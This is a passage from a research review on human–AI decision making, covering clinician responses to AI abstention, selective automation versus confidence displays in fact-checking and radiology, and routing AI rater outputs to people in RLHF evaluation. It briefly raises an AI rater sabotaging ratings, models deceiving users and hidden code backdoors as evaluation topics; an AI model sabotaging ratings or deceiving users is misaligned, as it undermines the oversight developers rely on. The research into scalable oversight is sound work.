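| Measure | No AI | Harmful scores shown | Harmful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
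| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnostic false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnostic false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Bad scores led clinicians both to give unneeded treatments and to miss needed ones. Withholding the scores returned unneeded treatment to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Accuracy with the scores withheld (55%) did not differ significantly from accuracy without AI (62%), but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

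The evidence for a rise in missed treatments warrants caution. The study's preregistered primary outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which recovered almost completely when the scores were withheld. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Every clinician saw the patients without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with unaided decisions. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because assignment was random, and their rates of missed treatment were nearly identical.

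Clinicians still benefited from the scores they saw when the system withheld others. On the conditions for which the model was mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw all the scores and 83% when the system withheld the harmful ones. Weighting the two sets of conditions by the number in each gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73%, 75% and 77%. Withholding gave the highest overall accuracy, even though it led clinicians to miss more treatments on the conditions where the model abstained.

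### A rule built from the right answers

Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to withhold by comparing them with the patients' true diagnoses. They added some noise so that the rule also withheld a few correct predictions. The rule withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and only about one in ten of those 28 was right. No hospital could use this rule, because it would need to know the diagnosis already. But it let the researchers measure how clinicians respond to abstention separately from the quality of any particular uncertainty estimate.

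A working confidence threshold would withhold different predictions from the ones in the study. When a calibrated model chooses the likelier of two answers, it is right at least half the time, even on its least certain cases. Showing those predictions would probably do less harm than showing the study's, so withholding them would help less. A threshold would also still let people see the model's confident errors. The drop in treatment accuracy from 62% to 50% gives some idea of the harm those errors could do.

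The researchers also compared groups of clinicians, but these comparisons were exploratory and not tested for significance. Bad scores reduced treatment accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. Withholding the scores recovered 13 points for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants but only 2 for the physicians. Missed treatments stayed 10 and 11 points above the rate without AI in the two groups, respectively.

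Experience with clinical decision support tools seemed to matter more. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatments were 13 points higher when the model withheld its scores than when there was no AI. Among the 78 who had used one, the difference was only 2 points. Clinicians who had used these tools may better understand what an abstention means, but they were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, so the cause is unclear.

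### Why a missing score might lead to undertreatment

Clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as "the model found nothing". This should make them less likely to diagnose or treat the condition whether or not the patient has it, raising false negatives and lowering false positives. In diagnosis, false negatives did rise by 7 points and false positives fell by 7. The treatment results fit only partly, because unneeded treatment did not fall. Before starting, the clinicians had correctly answered once that an abstention was not a "no", but this doesn't prove that they remembered it when treating a patient.

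Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias as an explanation. This is the tendency to think something is more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, a clinician may think mainly about pneumonia. This would help explain why abstention did no such harm in the wildlife experiment, where the model had only one answer to give or withhold. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing patients whose remaining scores point to another disease with those whose remaining scores are all low, but the study does not report this comparison.

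Abstention may also make a case seem harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the difficulty of cases with potentially harmful predictions at 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all the scores and 1.27 with some withheld. The change is small, but it fits the idea that people take abstention as a sign of difficulty. Bondi and colleagues think their participants became more accurate by concentrating harder, but the clinicians did not become more accurate. This may be because looking again at a photograph can reveal a distant animal, whereas rereading an ambiguous patient record may only make a doctor less sure. An unsure doctor might then hold back treatment, but neither study tested this.

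People's accuracy on deferred cases can also change for a reason unrelated to the message. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) examined systems trained to defer and found that an uneven mix of classes in the training data affected which cases the systems sent to people. In its user study, participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their cases. Exploratory analysis suggested that they were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical answers. This matters most for selective automation. A radiologist who receives mostly scans with bleeding, for example, might start to miss some of the bleeds.

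### What abstention does to later advice

Withholding some answers can also affect how people treat the advice an AI does give. In a preregistered experiment from October 2026, Wolczynski and colleagues analysed 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. Each decision had two good options, and the AI's advice always favoured one of them. One group got no advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the experiment, while the other got advice every time. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

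| Participants | AI always advised | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 with the highest self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The model's earlier abstentions made people who rated themselves as experts more willing to accept advice. Willingness fell among the others, but not significantly, though the difference between the effects on the two groups was significant. People's actual accuracy on earlier decisions did not predict how they responded to abstention.

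Among self-rated experts, abstention seems mainly to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first answer was poor. Experts who always got advice accepted it in 57% of these cases early on and 41% later. In the group with abstentions, experts' acceptance went from 61% to 67%. On the last two decisions, 87% of the final answers from experts in this group were good, compared with 78% from experts who always got advice. For everyone else, the figures were 85% with abstentions and 90% without.

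Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to lower mental effort, because the experts had fewer recommendations to compare with their own judgement. The experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that lower effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a difference of 15.

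Disagreement with the AI is another possible cause. On two of the middle decisions, the AI that always gave advice recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen a good one. People in that group disagreed with the AI about three times before the final decisions, compared with once in the other group. The researchers found no sign that people who had more disagreements accepted less advice later, but the group included only 55 self-rated experts, too few to rule out an effect.

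The instructions may matter too. They told participants that the AI would give recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you", so a confident person could easily take its silence as approval. Telling participants that the model was uncertain might have a different effect, but the experiment did not test this.

Because the AI abstained at random and its advice was always good, the experiment also shows how much unnecessary abstention reduced the share of good decisions. Across the four middle decisions, 83% of final answers were good in the group with abstentions, compared with 91% in the group that always got advice.

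### How people rate refusals

People were more satisfied with an AI's false answers than with its refusals in an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, September 2026). The 599 participants rated the AI's responses to 18 general questions. Depending on the group, the AI refused none, two or four of the questions, and half of its other responses were deliberately false. Participants still rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

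When the AI refused twice, explaining that it had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, giving these reasons made no significant difference. Participants who most disliked uncertainty gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused, and were worse at telling true answers from false ones.

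Refusals did not make people trust the remaining answers more. Participants rated the answers as equally accurate whether the AI refused some questions or none, so they seem to have taken a refusal as a sign of doubt about that question, not of higher standards overall. Their equal ratings were correct, since half the answers were false in every group. Wolczynski and colleagues also found that abstention did not raise people's confidence in the advice they still received. If a system's abstentions remove many of its errors, users may need to be told this or learn it from feedback.

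Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to how often a model should abstain. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on human ratings may reward guessing. However, people who disliked individual refusals did not rate the system lower on average, and Papenmeier and colleagues also found no loss of trust in software that abstained. People in that study gave equally high ratings to software that was wrong on every ambiguous phrase, so the ratings may only reflect that they hadn't noticed the errors.

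### Which remedies researchers have tested

Jabbour and colleagues suggest training clinicians to keep considering a condition when the model abstains, but they did not test this. The effect was smaller among clinicians with experience of decision support, which is only weak evidence that training would work. A single question about what deferral means was evidently not enough to prevent the effect.

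Clearer wording might help, for example "The model cannot tell. Heart failure remains possible." Jabbour and colleagues tested only one message, and Nahar and colleagues measured how reasons affected people's ratings, not their decisions. To make their instructions clear and credible, Wolczynski and colleagues tried out different versions on 360 people, but they used only one version in the group with abstentions. None of these experiments shows which wording leads to the best decisions.

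Bondi and colleagues tested hiding the model's prediction with and without a message saying that the model had abstained. People were less accurate without the message. This may not apply to a screen with several scores, but a missing score is obvious there anyway. To hide the abstention, the system would have to remove every score for that patient, including the helpful ones. Under selective automation, staff can infer from receiving a case that the model was unsure about it.

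A system can also give people more help on the cases it defers. In a pilot study, *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) tested a language model that offered guidance along with deferred cases. Every participant was more accurate with the guidance than without it, and on average they also outperformed the model. The guidance helped them answer correctly even in some cases the model got wrong. In the wildlife experiment, by contrast, showing the prediction alone did harm. People may be able to judge an uncertain answer better when they have more to go on than a label, but the guidance study was only a pilot, and the tasks in the two studies were very different.

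*Too Much of the Same* proposes warning people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but this warning has not been tested. Hospitals might also use a checklist that makes clinicians assess every condition, including those without a score. But clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' survey were already asked to rate the likelihood of all three conditions for each patient before choosing treatments, and they still missed more needed treatments.

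## An experiment that compares display with automation

Most of the experiments described so far tested a single design, so they can't show whether the same people would do better with a confidence display or with selective automation. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two using the same task and the same AI. They also developed a way to use a single experiment to work out which cases to automate and what to show people on the rest.

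Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. The researchers had 41,969 statements with known answers, of which 65.4% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in mid-2024, and it had no internet access. For each statement, the researchers took the probability that the model gave to "true" rather than "false" as its next word. To calibrate these probabilities, they sorted them into 200 bins and replaced each one with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

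The researchers recruited an online sample meant to resemble the US adult population. They told participants that the AI's probabilities were calibrated and checked that they understood this. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and saw the correct answer after each statement.

### Comparing assisted people with automation

Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. A system that decides alone picks the more likely answer, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At x = 0.1, for example, it answers "false" and is right 90% of the time.

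V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. It includes the effects of their knowledge, their web searches, their trust in the AI and any effort they save by relying on it. A designer therefore needs to know only how often people are right at each x, not why they respond as they do. If accuracy is the only goal, the system should classify a statement itself when V(x) is lower than max(x, 1 − x) and otherwise give it to a person.

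An ideal Bayesian, who combines all the evidence correctly, would be at least as accurate as automation, because they would depart from the AI's likelier answer only when their own information made the other answer more probable. V(x) would then be at least max(x, 1 − x) for every x, and automation could save time but could not prevent errors. If V(x) is lower, people are combining the evidence badly and would do better by copying the AI's likelier answer.

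The shape of V determines what the system should show people. V is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. Suppose the AI's probability is 0.24 for half of a set of statements and 0.81 for the other half. The system could show these probabilities or show their average, 0.525, every time. By the experiment's estimates, people get 73% right at 0.24 and 79% right at 0.81, for an average of 76%, but only about 63% at 0.525. When V is convex, merging probabilities like this never helps, so the system should show the exact probability on every case it gives to a person.

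Convexity can fail if people stop trying when the AI looks certain. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters made better decisions with a less precise AI because they tried harder.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x. So a message of 70% must lead to the same accuracy whether the AI gave every statement 70% or the system averaged over statements at 50% and 90%. Under this assumption, one estimate of V is enough to predict the accuracy of untested designs.

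### Estimating V and choosing the designs

In July 2024, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each and saw x every time. They were right on 73.5% of their judgments, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have reached by copying the AI. But at x = 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time, while automation would have been right half the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, automation was more accurate than participants.

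The estimated V was approximately convex, so the best design was to automate every statement outside the range from 0.33 to 0.69 and show people the AI's probability on the rest, a little under half of the statements. The system would automate even a statement at x = 0.70, where the AI is wrong 30% of the time, because assisted people would be wrong slightly more often.

The researchers also found the best design under restrictions. If the system can automate cases but can't show x on the others, it should automate slightly more, leaving people only the statements with x between about 0.40 and 0.67 and showing them only that 57% of these are true. If the system can't automate anything, it should show x on every statement. A simpler "stoplight" display, which shows only 24%, 57% or 81%, should do nearly as well.

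### Testing five designs

In September 2024, another 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five designs, in random order. The time in the table is an average over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, with x shown on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automation, with x hidden on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
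| Stoplight display on every statement | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Full display on every statement | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| No automation and no display | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The predictions come from the first stage, and the prediction for full display is the accuracy measured there. In the two automated designs, participants judged only the statements the system left to them. The researchers calculated the accuracy of the automated answers from the calibrated probabilities.

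Automation with display was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than display alone and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Both differences were statistically significant. Automation with display also took less than half as much human time as display alone. People who saw x on every statement would have been right slightly more often if they had copied the AI.

Once the system automated the confident cases, showing x on the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V is fairly flat in the middle range because an estimate of 45% or 60% that a statement is true gives people little information. But when people had to decide every case, showing x raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. A display is therefore much more valuable where a law or policy rules out automation.

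The predictions were furthest off for people without the AI, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people, which violates the assumption behind V. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) stress that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI rely on overlapping information.

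As an extreme case, suppose a person knows exactly what the AI knows. If the AI gives every statement a 50% chance of being true, the person can only guess and will get about half right. If it gives half the statements 0% and the other half 100%, the person gets every one right, even if the system shows only the 50% average. In the fact-checking experiment, what people knew overlapped little with what the AI knew. Among statements with the same correct answer, the correlation between people's unaided estimates and the AI's was between 0.13 and 0.20.

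Unlike most methods for learning to defer, this method also accounts for how people respond to the selection of cases they receive. For example, a system might automate only the statements above 58%, labelling them true, and tell people how many of the rest are true. If people judged the rest as they do without selection, they would get 61.2% right. V predicts 65.3%, because people would expect more false statements. The experiment did not test this design.

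### Why people under-responded to the AI

People can give too little weight to an AI's advice because they distrust the AI or because they trust themselves too much. To distinguish these causes, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how useful people's own information was from the answers they gave without the display. They then estimated how people combined this information with x when x was displayed, and compared that with a statistical model that combined the two correctly.

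Overconfidence was the main cause. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The participants' stated probabilities also suggest overconfidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. The analysis that separates the causes was not preregistered, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

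A simplified version of the model shows how overconfidence leads to errors. It converts each probability to odds, raises the odds to a power that represents the weight a person gives that source, and multiplies the results. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true (odds of 4 to 1), and a person's own search suggests 30% (3 to 7). If the two sources are independent, both should have a weight of 1. The combined odds are then 12 to 7, or 63%, so the person should answer "true". Participants' estimated weights were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own information. These weights give 44%, so the person answers "false".

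This fits the experiments by Ma and colleagues, in which calibrating people's confidence in themselves reduced under-reliance. But feedback alone did not solve the problem, since participants saw the right answer after every statement and their accuracy still barely improved over 30 or 40 statements.

Confident predictions also made people try less hard. They spent about 40% less time on a statement at x = 1 than at x = 0.5, and searched less. The effect on their decisions was modest. The researchers estimated how often people would have been right using only their own information. Showing x reduced this estimate by 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI rated below 25%, but by only about 0.1 points overall.

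A designer might try to offset the under-response by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for instance by showing 100% whenever x is at least 0.75. In predictions from the first-stage data, the best exaggeration raises accuracy without automation to 74.7% if people keep taking the numbers at face value. Once they learn what the numbers really mean, accuracy falls to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for an honest display.

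Better ways of combining people's judgements with the AI's would have added little in this task. A statistical classifier that used both x and the probabilities people reported after seeing x reached 75.3%, barely above the 74.9% measured for automation with display.

### The estimate for a stronger model

The August 2026 version of the study estimates what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The researchers asked Sol for its probability on 5,000 of the statements, calibrated the answers and combined them with the V they had measured in 2024.

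| Model | AI alone | Display on every statement | Automation with display | Statements left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people would judge 455 of every 1,000 statements, and the system would get about 23 more right than the AI alone. With Sol and web search, people would judge 139, and the system would get only about four more right. Most of these statements are near the edge of the range where people have an advantage, so each review gains little. Showing people Sol's probability on every statement would produce about 34 fewer right answers per 1,000 than using Sol alone.

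These estimates assume that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. That may not hold when the person and the model can both search the web, because a person who finds the same page as the model adds no new evidence.

Some of Sol's apparent errors are due to faulty answers in the database. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that 12 of the official answers were wrong or ambiguous. If that share held generally, Sol's real error rate would be nearer 5% than 14%. The faulty answers also affect measured human accuracy, so it isn't clear how correcting them would change the share of statements worth giving to people.

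### Radiologists with and without AI

Two of the same researchers, Agarwal and Moehring, had already worked with Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz to test AI assistance on professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

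The AI ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUROC of 0.85. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The estimates became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history did bring the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' judgement, so the radiologists could contribute useful information.

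Uncertain predictions were nearly useless but harmless in the fact-checking experiment, but they may have misled the radiologists because the radiologists and the AI were looking at the same image. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition, and a shadow on an X-ray raises the chance to 40%. The radiologist notices the shadow but knows the patient has no cough, and lowers the estimate to 30%. The AI, which has only the image, shows 40%. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the estimate should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's number as independent evidence counts the shadow twice and arrives at 53%.

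In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists double-counted in this way and also gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In the example, that smaller weight would still move the estimate in the wrong direction, to about 36%. Unlike the fact-checkers, the radiologists did not give too much weight to their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

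Confidence may also matter for professionals. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists, using 15 findings per X-ray. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller went with about half a point more improvement, as large as the average improvement. The association was weaker and not significant with another common measure of calibration, and it does not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy better would help.

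Amin and colleagues offer a theory of how double-counting affects the choice of design. If the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, assistance helps even people who double-count. With moderate overlap, they do worse with a weak AI and better with a strong one. With high overlap, assistance is never the best choice, so the system should switch from the person alone to the AI alone once the AI is good enough. In all three cases, automation eventually becomes the best choice if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better.

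Agarwal and colleagues looked for the best way to divide the X-rays by comparing the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI at each level of the AI's prediction. They set the cost of a reading at $10 and inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed condition. For airspace opacity, one of the two main conditions, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed condition costs less than $100. If a missed condition costs so much that the cost of a reading hardly matters, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI.

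This last division would save about $4.90 per case compared with having radiologists read every case, and would reduce the harm from errors. Even an ideal Bayesian would not decide every case, because a radiologist's time costs money. At $10,000 per missed condition, the AI would still handle 21% of cases on which the Bayesian would reach the same decision.

The results of both experiments therefore support automating the cases where the AI is confident, but they differ on whether to show people the AI's probability in uncertain cases. Showing it makes little difference in fact-checking, while withholding it is usually better for X-rays. An organisation would need to test whether showing the probability helps its own staff, especially where they and the AI work from the same evidence.

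### How far the rule extends

The fact-checkers were amateurs who spent less than a minute on a typical statement. Professional fact-checkers would probably have a higher V, which would widen the range of cases worth giving to people. Adjusting the design to the amateurs' skill, effort or overconfidence raised predicted accuracy by half a point at most, but the amateurs may have differed less from one another than from professionals.

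V may also change as people get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They initially rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none. An estimate of V from the first month would not have described their later behaviour or many of the individual radiologists. The drop in rejections doesn't by itself show that decisions improved.

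The advice to show people the exact probability applies in fewer cases than the advice to automate. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes showing people fewer, broader categories to offset their biases while leaving the decisions to them. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a two-category signal beat full disclosure in that study, where people had no information that the AI lacked. Automation would have done better still, so the signal is useful mainly where people must make the decision.

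Another approach is to show information only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a system that learns when to do this. On benchmark data, it outperformed both always showing the information and never showing it. In two user studies, its advantage over letting people choose when to see the information varied by task, perhaps because people follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

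The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.69 also depend on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. If 100 statements each have an 80% chance of being true, about 20 are false. Automation labels them all true and gets 80 right. A person who catches 10 of the false ones but wrongly rejects 12 true ones gets 78 right, so the rule selects automation. But if publishing a false statement counts as a loss of 5 and rejecting a true one as a loss of 1, the person's errors add up to 62, compared with 100 for labelling everything true and 80 for labelling everything false. The rule can account for such differences if V measures the expected loss from people's decisions instead of their accuracy, but the thresholds then have to be estimated again.

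Automation is right with probability max(x, 1 − x) only while the AI stays calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated it on the same database they used in the experiment, where they had the correct answer to every statement. A service that checks new claims would not have those answers. The second stage could not have revealed a loss of calibration, because it calculated the accuracy of automated answers from x.

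The advantage of automation also depends on how one measures success. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how far the stated probabilities were from the truth, so that calling a true statement 70% likely counts as a deviation of 30 points. The average deviation was 33.8 points with display alone and 33.2 with automation and display, a much smaller improvement than the 2.6-point gain in accuracy. Automation without display brought no improvement. Neither measure takes into account whether anyone could notice an error, and under the most accurate design no person saw more than half of the statements.

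## Combining human and AI judgement when checking AI outputs

AI developers pay people to judge what their models write, and use the judgements to train and test the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same prompt. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which describes these steps, points out that the standard method treats disagreement among raters as random noise. But if raters consistently prefer answers that only look right, the model learns to write them.

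Human ratings are an imperfect standard. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many raters make up a preference on the spot. In the data they examined, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from Google DeepMind, argue that developers shouldn't use AI raters alone, even though they are easier to scale and often more accurate than people. A capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings, and people remain the authority on what people want. The study's third reason is easier to test than these two: it expects people to keep catching some errors that AI raters miss. A developer can accept the AI's ratings when it is confident, and have people rate the rest after seeing the AI's rating, confidence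 or evidence. Jain and colleagues tested these approaches together.

### Routing sentences by confidence

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. The paper's invented example is a statement that certain elements fertilise algae, from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

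The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its rating was the most common label, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that produced that label, so confidence could range from 50% to 100%.

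The human raters were 475 people from the online platform Prolific, who had not been selected for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web, and each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for the AI. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, so that figure is uncertain.)

The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority vote 71.3%. Using the human majority vote on these sentences and the AI's rating on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The overall gain was only 1.6 points because the 10.8-point improvement applied to just 15% of the sentences, but it was statistically significant.

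Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the measured gain is probably too high. But other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and the gain at 0.62 was larger with a later set of human ratings. Nobody has shown that the threshold would work as well on new sentences.

Routing also leaves the AI's confident errors uncorrected. The AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences left to it, so about 125 errors remained that none of these raters saw. The human majority made about 80 errors on the other 280 sentences, and better human ratings can reduce only those 80.

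### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. The answer was not obvious, because the AI was less accurate than the people on these sentences. The study had ten groups of about 72 raters each, with nobody in more than one group. Nine groups each saw a different selection from the AI's output, and the tenth saw none of it.

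The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences under three of these conditions. "Evidence" means quotations the AI had selected from web pages, shown with its search results but without its conclusions.

| What raters saw | AI's label right | AI's label wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
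| Search results, evidence, reasoning and labels | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. Raters who saw the reasoning and labels did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Those who saw only search results and evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. They had to reach their own conclusion, and the quoted evidence could still help them when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

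Raters who saw the AI's confidence along with its reasoning and labels were still significantly less accurate than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though its confidence on these sentences was at most 62% and the screen described such values as low. Raters who saw only the label and the confidence were also significantly less accurate than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing the label alone did not cause a statistically significant drop in accuracy.

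Two other forms of help had little effect on accuracy. Raters who saw only search results took the longest and were about as accurate as unaided raters. In a "debate" condition, raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They were right 64.9% of the time, slightly but not significantly less often than unaided raters. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the arguments because there was so much text, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides.

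The results for evidence-only assistance are promising but not strong. It was the only one of the nine forms to improve overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023), and with nine comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues therefore collected more ratings with this form of help, from 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system from 89.3% to 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join this round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

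Paying for accuracy did not stop over-reliance. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this bonus, unaided raters were more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but raters who saw the reasoning and labels still did significantly worse than unaided raters on those sentences. The advantage of evidence-only assistance shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

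### Why the benefit faded with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience with this task and with similar tasks for other teams. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences. On the 280 uncertain sentences, it was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the experiment with ten groups.

Practice had therefore improved raters' performance as much as the AI's evidence had when it raised less experienced raters to 73.3%. Raters had probably learned to find and judge sources themselves, so the AI's selection added little to what they would have found anyway. The study did not test this directly, and the most able raters may also have been the most likely to return.

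| Ratings used on the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| Practised raters, no AI output | 90.3% |
| Practised raters, search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised raters, full AI output with confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still helped, but evidence made no significant difference. The full AI output now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This is expected as raters improve, because the more often a rater is right, the more accuracy they lose by deferring to an AI that is right 60% of the time. A developer that tested its display on new staff could end up making experienced staff less accurate.

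### A wider range of tasks

Two studies in 2026 tried to extend these results beyond fact-checking. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included graduate-level science questions, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI rater was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 420 people recruited through Prolific provided the unaided ratings.

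Xu and colleagues set the routing thresholds on some of the items and tested them on 952 others. The AI was right on 68.9% of these and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than the AI alone. The study was far too small to rule out chance as the cause of such a gain. The rules left between 93% and 99% of the items to the AI.

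Even a perfect router could have gained only about nine points, because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the items. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call this share the opportunity. They call the share on which the AI is right and people are wrong the risk:

- opportunity = P(human right and AI wrong)
- risk = P(human wrong and AI right)

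A perfect router picks a right answer whenever either the AI or the people have one, so its accuracy equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity. Sending every item to people gives the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity minus the risk. A real router beats the AI only if the items it sends to people contain more opportunity than risk. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, opportunity exceeded risk by 10.8 points on the 280 uncertain sentences.

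Shi and colleagues measured both quantities on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task and which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, and each item's human answer was the most common of three. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI rater, the results were:

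| Measure | Share of items |
|---|---|
| AI right | 65.3% |
| Human vote right | 62.5% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% |
| Risk | 15.5% |
| Perfect router right | 78.0% |

These shares come from tasks chosen to be hard for models. Shi and colleagues searched more than 40 benchmarks for ones where a test model scored below 70%. They rejected several because models had almost solved them, including one on finding hidden backdoors in code, where the model scored 95.8%. The opportunity is probably much smaller on tasks like these.

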